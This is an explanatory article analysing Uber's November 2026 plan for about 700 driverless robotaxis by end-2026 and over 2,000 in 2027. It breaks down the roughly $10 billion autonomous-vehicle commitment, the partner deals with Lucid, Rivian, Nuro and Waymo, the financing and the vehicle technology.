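# Uber's plan to spend $10 billion on autonomous vehicles and run 2,000 robotaxis by the end of 2027

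## What did Uber announce in November 2026?

Uber, the American ride and delivery company, announced on Wednesday 4 November 2026 that it expects to have about 700 fully driverless vehicles on its app by the end of the year and over 2,000 in 2027. The vehicles are robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers while software does the driving. Roughly half of the 2,000 are to run in the United States and the rest in Europe, Asia and the Middle East, across about 20 cities in total. On the same day, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, spoke of a commitment of about $10 billion to autonomous vehicles. The two figures are separate, though some reports treated $10 billion as the price of 2,000 cars. The $10 billion is a commitment over several years that includes buying shares in other companies. The 2,000 figure covers all the robotaxis expected on the app, whoever pays for them.

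### Where each figure comes from

The vehicle counts have the firmest source, Uber's own release of its third-quarter results. Uber (2026) quoted Khosrowshahi as saying that its work on autonomous vehicles had reached "commercial execution". He put the fleet at "approximately 700 fully driverless vehicles" by the end of 2026 and "over 2,000 in 2027". The release's formal outlook, which investors check against results three months later, gives ranges for fourth-quarter bookings and earnings but no number of vehicles. Uber also lists "expect" among the words that mark a forward-looking statement, from which actual results may differ materially. The 2,000 is therefore the chief executive's stated expectation, which carries some weight, but less than financial guidance and much less than a contract.

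The geographic details come from press reports. InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There* reports that the cars are planned for 20 cities, with half the cars in the United States and half across three other regions. UA.News' *Uber перевищив прогноз виручки у третьому кварталі*, a Ukrainian summary of CNBC's report, gives the same even split but describes the other regions only as international markets. The plan averages 100 cars per city, though the number probably varies widely between cities.

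Asianet Newsable traced the $10 billion figure to an interview that Khosrowshahi gave CNBC, in which he also conceded that autonomous rides currently earn Uber less than rides with a human driver. InsideEVs placed the figure in Uber's earnings call with analysts. He may well have repeated it there, but the timing suggests that the interview came first. secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026) records that Uber filed its results at 6:55 a.m. New York time, and Uber had scheduled the call for 8:00. A Chinese news flash, 新浪汽车's *优步CEO达拉·科斯罗萨西表示，我们已承诺未来在自动驾驶汽车领域投入约100亿美元。* (2026), is timestamped 20:25, and its headline quotes Khosrowshahi as saying that Uber has committed about $10 billion to autonomous vehicles. If that is Beijing time, it was 7:25 a.m. in New York and the call had not begun.

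### Four loose versions

The smallest of several errors in coverage of the announcement is the day of the call. InsideEVs put it on Tuesday, but Uber and finanzen.at's *Uber* (2026) both give the date as 4 November 2026, which was a Wednesday.

UA.News' *Uber plans to add 2,000 robotaxis by the end of 2027* is more misleading, because its title presents the planned total as an increase. Khosrowshahi's sentence describes one fleet at two dates, and finanzen.at's account of the call has the number "growing to 2,000". If Uber reaches 700 vehicles first, it will therefore have to add about 1,300 in 2027. Read literally, the UA.News title would mean a fleet of 2,700 at the end of that year.

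The release gives the deadline as "in 2027", while Zacks' *UBER Q3 Earnings Call Highlights AV Expansion and Mobility Challenges* (2026), a summary of the call, reports that Khosrowshahi is aiming for more than 2,000 robotaxis "by the end of 2027". Either wording gives Uber until 31 December, so the difference hardly matters in practice. Neither sets a mid-year target, so a slow spring would not by itself mean that Uber had missed its goal.

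The most serious confusion concerns the $10 billion, which is not the price of buying a fleet of robotaxis. InsideEVs reported that Uber wants to spend it "to get 2,000 robotaxis into its global fleet", which works out at $5 million a car. Three months earlier, TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026) had linked the same sum to a fleet that would work out at about $83,000 a car. With a sixtyfold difference in the implied price, the two reports cannot both be describing a purchase. The 120,000 figure is a long-term ambition, and InsideEVs noted that Uber has set no date for reaching it.

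### What counts as fully driverless

Only fully driverless vehicles count towards the 700 and the 2,000. A self-driving car doesn't count if it has a safety operator on board, a person whose job is to take over if needed (Uber's executives tend to say "vehicle operator").

The industry classifies driving automation on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. Robotaxis are Level 4, which needs no human driver within a defined area and set of conditions, which may limit the car to certain streets, speeds or weather. Outside those limits, the service does not offer the ride, or the car brings itself to a safe stop. A Level 4 service can therefore be very good in one city and unavailable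 in the next, which is why robotaxi companies talk so much about cities.

A Level 4 car may still carry a safety operator, because the level describes only what the system is designed to do. Companies usually keep operators on board for months before removing them. Uber and NVIDIA's *NVIDIA to Launch L4 Software-Driven Robotaxis on Uber Across 28 Cities* (2026) sets out the usual sequence for Uber's partnership with the chip maker Nvidia. Cars first collect data on a city's streets to train the driving software, then launch to the public with operators on board, and run without operators only in the last stage. In a second project, Uber, the self-driving company Nuro and the carmaker Lucid tested with drivers for nearly a year before starting driverless tests in four Californian cities, according to UA.News' *Uber announced the launch of driverless robotaxis in 2027*, which draws on a Bloomberg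 report. Paying passengers are to follow in the first quarter of 2027.

The service still needs workers when no operator is in the car. In the Nuro and Lucid project, Uber will supervise trips remotely, and people will also have to charge, clean and repair the cars. Any cost comparison with a human driver should include these workers' wages.

The distinction also explains why Uber's counts of cities are not directly comparable. In Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 5 August, Khosrowshahi told analysts that autonomous vehicles were live on the app in seven cities and would be live in 15 by the end of the year. He was counting launches both with and without operators. The 20 cities in the November reports refer to the driverless fleet of 2027, so the difference between 15 and 20 does not mean that Uber will add five cities in a year.

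### A company that owns almost no cars

For most of its history, Uber has been an app that matches customers with drivers, who supply the cars and pay for fuel and repairs. Uber collects the fare, pays the driver, and uses the rest to cover insurance, marketing and its own staff, keeping whatever is left. When demand drops, drivers go home, and Uber pays nothing for their parked cars.

According to Uber's third-quarter accounts, customers made 4.1 billion trips between July and September 2026, 16 percent more than a year earlier. Uber counts each delivery as a trip. Gross bookings, the total that customers pay through Uber before drivers, restaurants and carriers get their share, rose 20 percent to $59.8 billion. Rides made up $29.5 billion of that, deliveries $28.5 billion and freight $1.8 billion. An average of 215 million people used the app each month, a figure that, as Observer pointed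 out, covers both rides and delivery.

Revenue, the part of gross bookings that Uber records as its own sales, came to $14.8 billion. It grew half as fast as bookings, and revenue from rides fell by 2 percent while ride bookings rose by 18 percent. Uber attributed 8 percentage points of the gap in total growth to changes in its business model, and aktiencheck.de's *Uber Quartalszahlen* (2026) gives the accounting for driver payments in Britain as an example. Because such changes affect revenue without changing the number of passengers, gross bookings better measure how much business passes through the app.

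In the same accounts, Uber reported operating cash flow of $2,639 million for the quarter and free cash flow of $2,535 million, which is operating cash flow less capital expenditure. Capital expenditure was therefore about $104 million, or less than 0.2% of gross bookings. Uber can spend so little because millions of drivers have bought the cars. A robotaxi has no driver to buy it, so a company has to pay for the vehicle before it earns its first fare and keep paying for it when demand is low.

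Two thousand cars is a very small fleet for a business of this size. In August Khosrowshahi said that robotaxis launched on Uber often made between the mid-20s and the low 30s of trips per vehicle per day. If all 2,000 cars were in service and made 30 trips every day, they would make 420,000 trips a week. Aktiencheck.de put Uber's recent weekly total at about 320 million rides and orders, so the robotaxis would account for roughly one in 760. Their share of rides alone would be higher, since many of the 320 million are meal orders.

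In August, Khosrowshahi said that autonomous vehicles were making hundreds of thousands of trips a week, compared with some 300 million on Uber, a share he put at less than 0.5 percent. It is not quite clear whether he meant trips on Uber or across the industry. He may have meant the industry, because even the 700 cars that Uber expects by the end of 2026 would make only about 147,000 trips a week at 30 a day each. Either way, robotaxis will not noticeably change Uber's totals in 2027, and the fleet matters as a test of whether the company can run robotaxis.

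The robotaxis also won't do much about the shortage that Khosrowshahi described in November, when he told CNBC that Uber had more demand than supply, meaning too few drivers and couriers. On the earnings call, according to Zacks, finance chief Krishnamurthy attributed the shortage to fuel costs in Brazil and India and to immigration in Canada. Neither Brazil nor Canada is in the regions InsideEVs lists for the robotaxis. Uber's remedy for now is to spend more to attract and keep drivers.

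### Why Uber does not build its own

Uber once planned to develop its own self-driving cars. In 2015 it set up a research centre in Pittsburgh, staffed largely with people hired away from Carnegie Mellon University, which became its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group. Drivers take the largest part of most fares, and Uber could keep that part if it owned the software. Otherwise, it might have to accept the terms of whichever company did. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sued Uber over trade secrets in 2017, and they settled in February 2018, with Uber giving Waymo some of its shares. Waymo now supplies cars to Uber's app in Austin and Atlanta and competes with Uber elsewhere.

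On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the unit's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first known case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. The federal National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The safety operator on board was looking at a phone. The board gave that distraction as the probable cause, and also faulted Uber for weak oversight of its operators and an inadequate safety culture. Uber took its self-driving cars off public roads until December, when it resumed testing on a much smaller scale.

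The unit was also expensive. According to the prospectus for its 2019 stock market listing, Uber spent $457 million on research for the unit and related programmes in 2018, when its main business was losing money. In December 2020 Uber agreed to transfer the unit to Aurora, a developer of self-driving software. Uber received no cash in the deal and instead invested $400 million in Aurora, which left it with about a quarter of Aurora's shares.

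Since then Uber has needed other companies for the software, and usually for the car as well. Khosrowshahi presents this as a strength. On the August call he compared self-driving systems to the large AI models behind chatbots, where several strong competitors emerged instead of the single winner many people had expected. He argued that if the same happens with self-driving, developers will need someone to bring them passengers in each city, and Uber wants to be the leading platform for this. Stephanie Brinley, an automotive analyst at Mobility Global, told Observer that Uber began as "the platform and the connector" and largely remains one, so a partnership with a vehicle maker suits it.

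The comparison leaves out the cars, which drivers used to supply. A developer of driving software may not want to own thousands of them, and a carmaker may not want to build them without a firm order. Uber has begun to fund the cars itself.

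## What is the $10 billion for?

Uber wants to spend the money on shares in its partners, on the depots and chargers that robotaxis need, and on the cars. In its *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks*, published on 5 August 2026, the company said it expected to commit over $10 billion in the coming years across "equity investments, infrastructure, and vehicle offtake commitments". An offtake commitment is a promise to buy part of a manufacturer's future output, which lets the manufacturer plan production before it has other customers.

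The three items cost Uber money in different ways. Uber pays for shares when it buys them and may be able to sell them later. Depots and chargers cost cash to build. A vehicle commitment may cost nothing for years, and may never cost Uber anything if another company buys the cars. The total is therefore probably larger than the cash Uber is certain to spend.

### From April to November

The $10 billion figure predates Uber's pledge. In April 2026, the Financial Times estimated that within a few years Uber's deals would cost it over $7.5 billion for robotaxi fleets and at least $2.5 billion for equity stakes, according to Observer, which cites a Reuters report. Mediafax's Romanian summary, *FT*, attributes the total to the newspaper's own calculations. Mediafax also wrote that Uber had already invested the money, which cannot be right because the deals depended on things its partners had not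 yet achieved.

Uber's own total in August was almost the same. On that month's earnings call, finance chief Balaji Krishnamurthy told analysts that Uber had already announced most of the investments in that total over the previous year or so. The pledge therefore contained little new money. Uber didn't explain how it reached its number, but it and the Financial Times probably counted many of the same deals.

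The total did not grow in November either. In a Chinese news flash from 新浪汽车, Khosrowshahi put it at about $10 billion, while Diario Financiero's *Uber redobla apuesta por vehículos sin conductor tras decepcionar a Wall Street* (2026), a Chilean report, puts it at "more than" $10 billion. In August Uber expected to commit the money, but according to the November flash it had committed it. Uber may have signed more contracts in between, though one translated sentence is thin evidence for that. The new information in November was the number of driverless cars and a rough date for when outside investors should start paying for them.

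### Mostly shares or mostly cars?

In the Financial Times estimate, three quarters of the money goes to fleets, but some reports of the August announcement seem to put most of it into shares. The Next Web, citing Reuters, described the commitment as "mostly as equity stakes in partners and support for their fleets". Hindustan Times wrote that much of the money would go toward equity investments, support for fleets and help with partners' vehicle commitments.

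"Mostly" and "much" apply to the whole list, which includes fleets as well as shares. Neither report gives an amount for shares alone, so shares may not be the largest item. Read this way, both sentences are compatible with the April estimate.

On the August call, Krishnamurthy described two uses for the money. One is stakes in the companies that write the driving software. The other is selective use of Uber's balance sheet to get operations started, through support for fleet operations, property and commitments to carmakers. He did not say how the $10 billion would be split between them.

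The transcript marks the word before "commitments" in his answer as indiscernible, but Longport's *UBER (Trans)*, a summary of the call, has "take-or-pay" at that point. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer owes money even if it refuses the goods, so Uber would have to pay for cars it could not use. Khosrowshahi said on the same call that Lucid's order came with "guaranteed volume", which also suggests a firm commitment, but he qualified the phrase with "kind of". The contracts may be firmer for some cars than for others. Readers can check this in the note on commitments in Uber's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where a company sets out the purchases it is bound to make.

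The published deals give a better idea of the split than either set of press reports.

### What Uber has promised to whom

The American electric-car makers Lucid and Rivian have the largest deals with published terms. Outlook Business' *Uber's $10 Bn Robotaxi Push Takes on Tesla, Waymo* reports that Uber first agreed to invest $300 million in Lucid in July 2025 and later raised both the investment and the order. S&P Global (2026) gives the terms of the Rivian investment and an additional budget for charging hubs. Chapman's *Uber is betting $1.25 billion on Rivian to build a fleet* (2026), written on the day of the announcement, is the better source for the size of the Rivian order. S&P Global describes the order as expanding to 40,000 cars, whereas Chapman describes an option to buy 40,000 in addition to the first 10,000.

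| Recipient | Uber's money | Cars | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid | $500 million, up from $300 million | At least 35,000, up from 20,000 | The cars use Nuro's driving software |
| Rivian | $300 million at first, up to $1.25 billion by 2031 | 10,000, with an option on up to 40,000 more | Later payments depend on autonomy targets |
| Nuro | Several hundred million dollars, exact sum undisclosed | None of its own | Part of the money depends on milestones |
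| Charging hubs | More than $100 million | None | None published |

Uber has also made smaller deals. WeRide, a Chinese developer of self-driving systems, announced a further $100 million from Uber in May 2025. That October, Avride, an American developer, announced up to $375 million in investments and other commitments from Uber and Avride's parent, Nebius.

Uber could pay Lucid and Rivian a total of $1.75 billion for shares. Nuro and the smaller partners could plausibly bring that to the $2.5 billion in the April estimate. Shares could make up most of the $10 billion only if Uber had several billion dollars of stakes whose size it has never published, but Krishnamurthy had said most of the investments were already public. The cars are therefore very likely the larger part.

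Uber may spend less than it has committed, mainly because some of the money depends on milestones. It starts by investing $300 million in Rivian and can keep the other $950 million if Rivian's self-driving system misses its targets, although headlines since March have used the full $1.25 billion figure. Uber can also decline to buy the last 40,000 of the 50,000 cars in the deal. It may not buy even the first 10,000 itself, since Chapman reports that Uber "or its fleet partners" would buy them.

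Krishnamurthy said in August that Uber chose this structure because the milestones let it track a partner's development and the investment gives it priority when the partner is ready to carry passengers. The partner gets money in stages and an order it can show other investors.

The conditions also mean that Uber spends least if self-driving cars disappoint. If every partner succeeds, Uber could have to make the later investments and pay for the deliveries within a few years of each other. It would be paying for technology that works, but it would still need enough cash to cover both.

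### Dividing the money by the cars

Khosrowshahi said on the August call that he expected the Lucid vehicle to cost $70,000 to $80,000. It isn't clear whether that includes all of Nuro's equipment, so a finished robotaxi may cost more.

At that price, 2,000 cars would cost $140 million to $160 million, or about 1.5 percent of the $10 billion. Dividing the $10 billion by 2,000 cars gives $5 million a car, which is more than 60 times too high. Uber also does not have to buy all 2,000. For example, Waymo owns the cars it runs for Uber in Austin and Atlanta, which number more than 500, according to Diario Financiero.

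Dividing $10 billion by 120,000 vehicles gives about $83,000 each, which is misleading because it looks like a sensible price for a robotaxi. The $10 billion includes shares and charging hubs, and the 120,000 may include cars that somebody else pays for. Using only the $7.5 billion that the Financial Times assigned to fleets gives $62,500. This excludes the shares but combines an April estimate with an August vehicle count. The result is lower than the Lucid price, perhaps because other models cost less or because fleet partners will buy some of the cars, but the calculation can't show which.

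At $70,000 to $80,000 a car, $7.5 billion would buy between 94,000 and 107,000 cars, and all 120,000 would cost $8.4 billion to $9.6 billion. The commitment is therefore about the right size for a fleet of 100,000 cars and far too large for the 2,000 planned by the end of 2027.

The 120,000 figure is less firm than it looks. Uber wrote in August that partners had "committed" approximately that many vehicles to its network over the coming years, and Fortune (2026) repeated this a month later. The Next Web reported that the Financial Times interpreted the figure as an ambition. The Daily Upside's *Uber Promises to Spend $10 Billion On Robotaxis as Growth Disappoints Investors* called it a "near-term goal", which is hard to reconcile with Uber's own timescale. Krishnamurthy said Uber was looking to deliver 120,000 vehicle commitments over the next few years, and cited many of them as cases where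 Uber's balance sheet would help.

It is unclear who has committed to what. Lucid and Rivian have agreed to supply cars, and Uber has agreed to buy them or find a buyer, so the same car could be described as either side's commitment. Firm orders at the two companies come to 45,000 cars. Rivian's option raises that to 85,000, about 70 percent of the 120,000 total. If Uber counts the option, 40,000 of the 120,000 are cars that nobody has yet agreed to buy.

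### Uber's money first, then other people's

Uber does not intend to pay for a fleet of that size alone. Kumaresan (2025), in *Uber CEO Hints At More Robotaxi Partnerships And Strong Investor Demand*, quoted Khosrowshahi as expecting "plenty of financing" once Uber could show how much a car earns per day. Khosrowshahi had already spoken to banks and to private equity firms, which invest in businesses on behalf of wealthy clients and pension funds.

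A year later, in August 2026, Uber was still evaluating how to do it, and Krishnamurthy said the company was working with financial sponsors on suitable structures. In the usual arrangement, investors or lenders buy the cars through a separate company and recover their money from the fares. Before agreeing, they want to know how many rides a car provides, how long it lasts and what they could sell it for if the operator failed. Little of this data exists for a new type of robotaxi, so Uber would pay for the first cars and collect it.

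In November, Khosrowshahi said Uber would keep funding robotaxis from its own resources during 2027 and look for third-party capital from 2028, once its fleet passes 10,000 vehicles, according to Diario Financiero. Zacks reports that Krishnamurthy expects limited capital deployment in the near term, with outside financing becoming more important beyond 2027. Both executives had described bringing in outside capital as the intention, though InsideEVs presents it as a fallback that Uber "might have to" use.

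Uber wants others to pay for the cars after the first 10,000, which would account for nearly all the spending on cars. At the Lucid price, the first 10,000 would cost $700 million to $800 million, and the other 110,000 would cost $7.7 billion to $8.8 billion. If lenders are willing to finance the later cars, Uber could spend far less than $7.5 billion on fleets. Otherwise, it will have to pay more itself or settle for fewer cars, and any firm purchase obligations will limit its ability to buy fewer.

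Uber has not said whether the $10 billion includes money from outside investors. In the August remarks, it wrote that external investors would "amplify Uber's investments", which suggests that their money would be in addition to Uber's own. But it also wrote that using third-party capital would preserve its balance sheet flexibility, which suggests that some of that capital would replace Uber's own.

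Krishnamurthy said that for every dollar Uber had invested in its partners, they had raised another $2.50 from other investors. At that rate, if Uber bought $2.5 billion in stakes, the partners would raise another $6.25 billion. The outside money pays for the partners' engineers and testing as well as any work they do for Uber, and it is separate from loans to buy a fleet. The ratio doesn't show that Uber's investment attracted the other investors, since some might have invested anyway.

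### Can Uber afford it?

Uber can afford the $10 billion on its present cash flow, since the whole commitment equals about one year's free cash flow. It had $10.1 billion of free cash flow in the year to June 2026, its first 12-month total above $10 billion, and *Uber Quartalszahlen* gives $10.4 billion for the year to September. Adam Ballantyne, an analyst at Cambiar Investors, which owns Uber shares, told Reuters that $10 billion was in line with his expectations, according to Hindustan Times. He thought Uber could need billions over the next four to five years to support its partners.

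If Uber spread the $10 billion evenly over five years, it would spend $2 billion a year, roughly a fifth of its free cash flow. Spending will probably start lower and rise as partners begin deliveries. If Uber had to buy all 2,000 cars planned for 2027 at the Lucid price, they would cost less than a week's free cash flow.

Uber has other large uses for its cash besides robotaxis. It aims to spend about half of its free cash flow on buying back its own shares, which at the current rate means $5 billion a year. It spent $3.5 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2026, but only $510 million of that in the second quarter, because it was buying a stake in Delivery Hero, a food delivery group based in Berlin. Uber spent about $4 billion that quarter on shares and derivatives that gave it an economic interest of roughly 37 percent in the company, and in July it agreed to buy Delivery Hero in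 a deal worth €13 billion.

Uber expects to complete its purchase of Delivery Hero in the second half of 2027, when it is also supposed to reach 2,000 driverless cars. In a typical year, Uber would have about $3 billion left after spending $5 billion on buybacks and $2 billion on robotaxis. It plans to pay for Delivery Hero with existing funds and debt. TechSpot reported in August that Krishnamurthy mentioned the takeover and autonomous vehicles together as growth projects Uber would support from its balance sheet.

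Uber reported $10.1 billion in unrestricted cash and short-term investments at the end of September, which is close to the amount it pledged, but this money is not all available for robotaxis because Uber also has a large acquisition to pay for. The balance was $5.4 billion at the end of June, and free cash flow of $2.5 billion accounts for only a little over half of the increase.

Free cash flow is also an imperfect guide to what robotaxis cost, because buying shares in another company does not count as capital expenditure. Uber reported $2.8 billion of free cash flow in the second quarter even though it put $4 billion into Delivery Hero. Investments in Lucid or Rivian won't reduce free cash flow either, but buying cars for Uber's own fleet will. If Uber spent $1.5 billion a year on those cars, a fifth of the Financial Times' $7.5 billion, its capital expenditure would rise to more than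 four times the third-quarter rate.

Analysts asked in August how the $10 billion would affect profits. Krishnamurthy replied that it would affect them as deployment grew and that Uber would give figures closer to the time.

In September Uber announced about 3,300 job cuts, a tenth of its workforce, to free money for investments that include robotaxis, according to Diario Financiero. In November Khosrowshahi told investors that Uber would hold back on further acquisitions in favour of autonomous vehicles and buybacks. Zacks also reports that his top priorities are autonomous vehicles and the growth of Uber's existing businesses. Uber is still obliged to buy Delivery Hero.

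### The risk of owning part of a supplier

In the third quarter Uber lost $476 million before tax on the revaluation of its equity investments, which was large relative to its net income of $512 million. When a listed company's share price changes, an investor such as Uber generally has to record the gain or loss in its own profit, even if it hasn't sold any shares.

These entries can be gains or losses. Uber recorded net gains of $1.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025. It valued its investments, mostly in listed companies, at $12.5 billion at the end of June. The latest loss was less than 4 percent of that total, an ordinary fall for a group of shares.

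The results do not break down the $476 million loss by holding, so it may have come partly from robotaxi partners or entirely from other investments. Even if Uber already owned all $2.5 billion of the stakes in the April estimate, they would make up only a fifth of the June portfolio.

The more serious risk is that Uber's investment and its supply of cars both depend on Lucid. If Lucid ran short of money, its shares would probably fall, its deliveries to Uber might be delayed, and Uber would have a reason to put in more cash to protect its order.

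Justin Post, a Bank of America analyst, asked about this on the August call, after unfavourable news about Lucid. Khosrowshahi replied that Lucid's new chief executive was taking tough but necessary steps on costs and quality, and that Nuro's software was going into the car without trouble. He also called Lucid's backer, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, a patient investor. The fund's support makes Lucid less likely to collapse, but Khosrowshahi is not a neutral judge of it, because the fund is also a large shareholder in Uber and has a representative on its board.

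Uber is investing in several partners and paying some of them in stages, which limits the damage if any one of them fails. If Rivian failed early, Uber could lose its first $300 million but would not owe the rest.

### How investors took it

Uber's shares fell 4.8 percent after the August announcement. Hindustan Times blamed both Uber's robotaxi spending and its profit forecast that day of 84 to 88 cents a share for the third quarter, below the 89 cents analysts had expected. Revenue also missed expectations, partly because of the accounting change in Britain. But a shareholder who had followed the deals since April would already have known about most of the robotaxi spending.

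Investors reacted more strongly in November than early reports suggested. Before the market opened, Uber's shares were up 0.87 percent at $67.19, according to RTTNews' *Uber Issues Q4 Outlook; Projects Gross Bookings Growth Of 18% To 22%* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *UBER CEO Targets 700 Fully Driverless Vehicles By Year-End* (2026) also reported a gain of about 1 percent. *Uber Quartalszahlen* reports that the shares rose about 7 to 8 percent during the day's trading, to more than $71.

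The shares rose even though Uber had again forecast lower earnings than analysts expected and Khosrowshahi had repeated the $10 billion commitment that morning. They moved in opposite directions on the two days despite the same commitment and a similarly weak forecast, so neither movement clearly shows what investors thought of the robotaxi spending. The title of Szumski's analysis for the research firm Morningstar, *Uber Earnings* (2026), credits strong growth in delivery with easing some of the concerns about rides. The shares had also touched their lowest price in a year a week before, so the rise may partly have been a rebound.

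The longer decline has more to do with robotaxis. Uber's shares were down about 13 percent for the year in August and about 19 percent by the morning of the November results. The Next Web and *Uber Quartalszahlen* both attribute the decline to fear that self-driving cars will take Uber's passengers. Investors with that fear may dislike the $10 billion cost, but they would have more reason to worry if Uber could not get the cars.

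## Where will the 2,000 robotaxis come from, and where will they run?

The cars will come from about a dozen developers of driving software, most of which work in only one or two of Uber's cities. Waymo has by far the largest fleet of known size, with more than 500 cars in Austin and Atlanta. More than 100 Lucids with Nuro's software are ready for driverless tests south of San Francisco. Uber has not divided the 2,000 among its partners, so the best guide to the rest is the list of cities where a partner has started or announced a start date.

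| City | Driving software | Car | On Uber's app | Safety operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin and Atlanta | Waymo | Jaguar I-Pace | Since 2025 | No |
| Las Vegas | Motional | Hyundai Ioniq 5 | Since March 2026 | No, since December 2026 |
| Las Vegas | Zoox | Zoox's own design | Since late 2026 | No |
| Dallas | Avride | Hyundai Ioniq 5 | Since December 2025 | Yes at launch |
| Abu Dhabi | WeRide | WeRide GXR | Since December 2024 | None on some trips since November 2025 |
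| Riyadh | WeRide | WeRide GXR | Since 2025 | Yes at launch |
| London | Wayve, then Baidu | – | Limited service by November 2026 | – |
| Tokyo | Wayve | Nissan Leaf | Due by the end of 2026 | – |
| Zagreb | Pony.ai | – | Due by the end of 2026 | – |
| Arlington, Texas | May Mobility | Toyota Sienna | Planned for 2026–27, possibly open | – |
| Dubai | WeRide and Baidu | – | Planned for 2026–27, possibly open | – |
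| San Francisco Bay Area | Nuro | Lucid Gravity | First quarter of 2027 | No, in tests |
| Houston | Nuro | Lucid Gravity | Later in 2027 | Yes, in tests |
| Munich | Momenta | – | Planned for 2026–27 | – |
| Los Angeles | Nvidia; Mobileye for Volkswagen | Volkswagen ID. Buzz and others | 2027 | – |

The table is current as of early December 2026 and covers only some of Uber's partners. A dash marks a detail that recent reports don't specify. Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante en la Bahía* (2026) cites an Axios report that Uber has agreements with more than 30 self-driving companies around the world.

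### Does Uber count Waymo's cars?

Uber has not said whether the 700 and the 2,000 include Waymo's cars, but they probably do. Uber (2026) described the 700 as fully driverless vehicles "on Uber", and Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta fit that description better than any other company's. They have no safety operator, and passengers there can book them only through Uber's app, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. Waymo plans to open its own app in both cities in January 2028, just after the deadline for the 2,000.

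The 700 would also be very hard to reach without Waymo. The other driverless cars known to be carrying Uber passengers in early December were Motional's and Zoox's in Las Vegas, WeRide's in Abu Dhabi, and perhaps some in London. Motional had removed its operators only that week. Without Waymo, these fleets together would have to be larger than Waymo's in Austin and Atlanta, and Uber would have had every reason to tell investors that.

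The answer greatly affects what the other partners have to supply. The figures below assume that Waymo's fleet for Uber stays at 500 cars. They also assume that half of the 2,000 will be in the United States, as InsideEVs reported.

| Cars needed from other partners | If Uber counts Waymo | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026, worldwide | 200 | 700 |
| End of 2027, worldwide | 1,500 | 2,000 |
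| End of 2027, United States | 500 | 1,000 |
| End of 2027, elsewhere | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If Waymo's cars count, Uber already had more than 70 percent of its 2026 target when it announced that target. The 2027 target would then be harder to meet, because Uber's other partners would have to grow from about 200 cars to 1,500, more than seven times as many. If Waymo's cars don't count, the other partners would have to roughly triple their fleet, from 700 cars to 2,000, but nothing in the announced launches shows that they will have 700 to start with.

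If Waymo's cars count toward the 2,000, Uber's other American partners need to supply only half as many. Either way, Uber needs about 1,000 driverless cars in Europe, Asia and the Middle East. If it has only 200 cars outside Waymo's fleet at the end of 2026, and some of those are in Las Vegas, its fleet abroad must grow at least fivefold in 2027.

About a quarter of Uber's target is outside its control, because Waymo owns those 500 cars and decides how many to send. The number may not stay at 500. InsideEVs reports that Waymo has about 4,000 cars and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. If its fleets in Austin and Atlanta grew at the same rate, they would reach 2,500 cars, more than Uber's entire target. Uber doesn't seem to expect that, since it plans to put half of the 2,000 abroad, and Waymo will need many of its new cars for new cities.

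If Uber's total of 700 vehicles includes Waymo's cars, more than 500 cars are counted in both that total and Waymo's 4,000. The fleet that Uber has assembled from other partners would then be smaller than reports imply when they compare the two totals as if the fleets were separate.

### Other doubtful cases

Uber has not published a rule for counting cars that take bookings from both its app and another company's. Amazon's Zoox started its Las Vegas service through its own app before it joined Uber's. If the same vehicles serve both apps, Uber could count all of them or only those available to its passengers at a given time. Counting them all would be simpler, and Uber's total would rise whenever Zoox added cars, even if few carried Uber passengers.

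The Lucids in the Bay Area have no operators, but they also carry no paying passengers and will not launch publicly until 2027, so on an ordinary reading they do not count toward the 700. But Uber's employees will soon start riding in them, and if Uber treated those rides as a service, the 100 or so cars would make up about a seventh of the 2026 total.

Sidewalk robots are easier to exclude from the 2,000. Uber uses small robots from Serve and Cartken to deliver meals, and these are literally driverless vehicles, but on Uber's August call Khosrowshahi treated them as part of the delivery business, separately from his targets for cars. The November reports all described the 2,000 as robotaxis, and Uber has given no sign that it meant anything else.

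Cars with safety operators do not count toward the total, so a partner can run a busy service for a year without adding to it, then add its whole fleet at once when it removes the operators.

### The Lucid Gravity with Nuro's software

The Lucid project is the clearest example of what makes up a robotaxi on Uber, because Uber is involved in nearly every part of it except the driving. Lucid, Nuro and Uber announced the programme in July 2025. On 24 November 2026, they said the cars had begun driving on public roads in the Bay Area with no safety operator on board.

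The Gravity is an electric SUV, and the robotaxi version carries cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras can read traffic lights, signs and brake lights, but they measure distance poorly and can work badly in glare or darkness. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, which gives the software a three-dimensional picture of nearby objects. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It shows less detail, but it works better in rain and fog and directly measures how fast an object is approaching. When one sensor performs badly, the car still has data from the others. Asianet Newsable's *Lucid, Uber Edge Closer To Taking On Tesla’s Robotaxis* (2026) contrasts this design with Tesla's, which relies mainly on cameras and so needs fewer parts.

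The software is the Nuro Driver, a Level 4 system that Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* describes as "end-to-end". In an end-to-end system, a neural network learns from recorded driving to turn sensor data into a path for the car. Older designs use separate programs to identify objects, predict their movements and choose a route between them. Developers of end-to-end systems often keep separate safety checks. Training the network takes a lot of data, which is one reason Khosrowshahi listed faster data collection among Uber's aims in August.

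The Gravity has a ring of lights on its roof that displays the passenger's initials and the status of the pickup, Infobae reports. The display is meant to help passengers find the right car on a crowded street, where they would normally check the number plate or look for the driver.

Lucid builds the vehicle, Nuro provides the driving system, and Uber supplies the passengers. Uber is also designing the experience inside the cabin and will provide the passenger controls and support. In most robotaxi services, remote staff answer passengers' questions and help when the software can't resolve a situation, such as a blocked street, but they do not steer the car.

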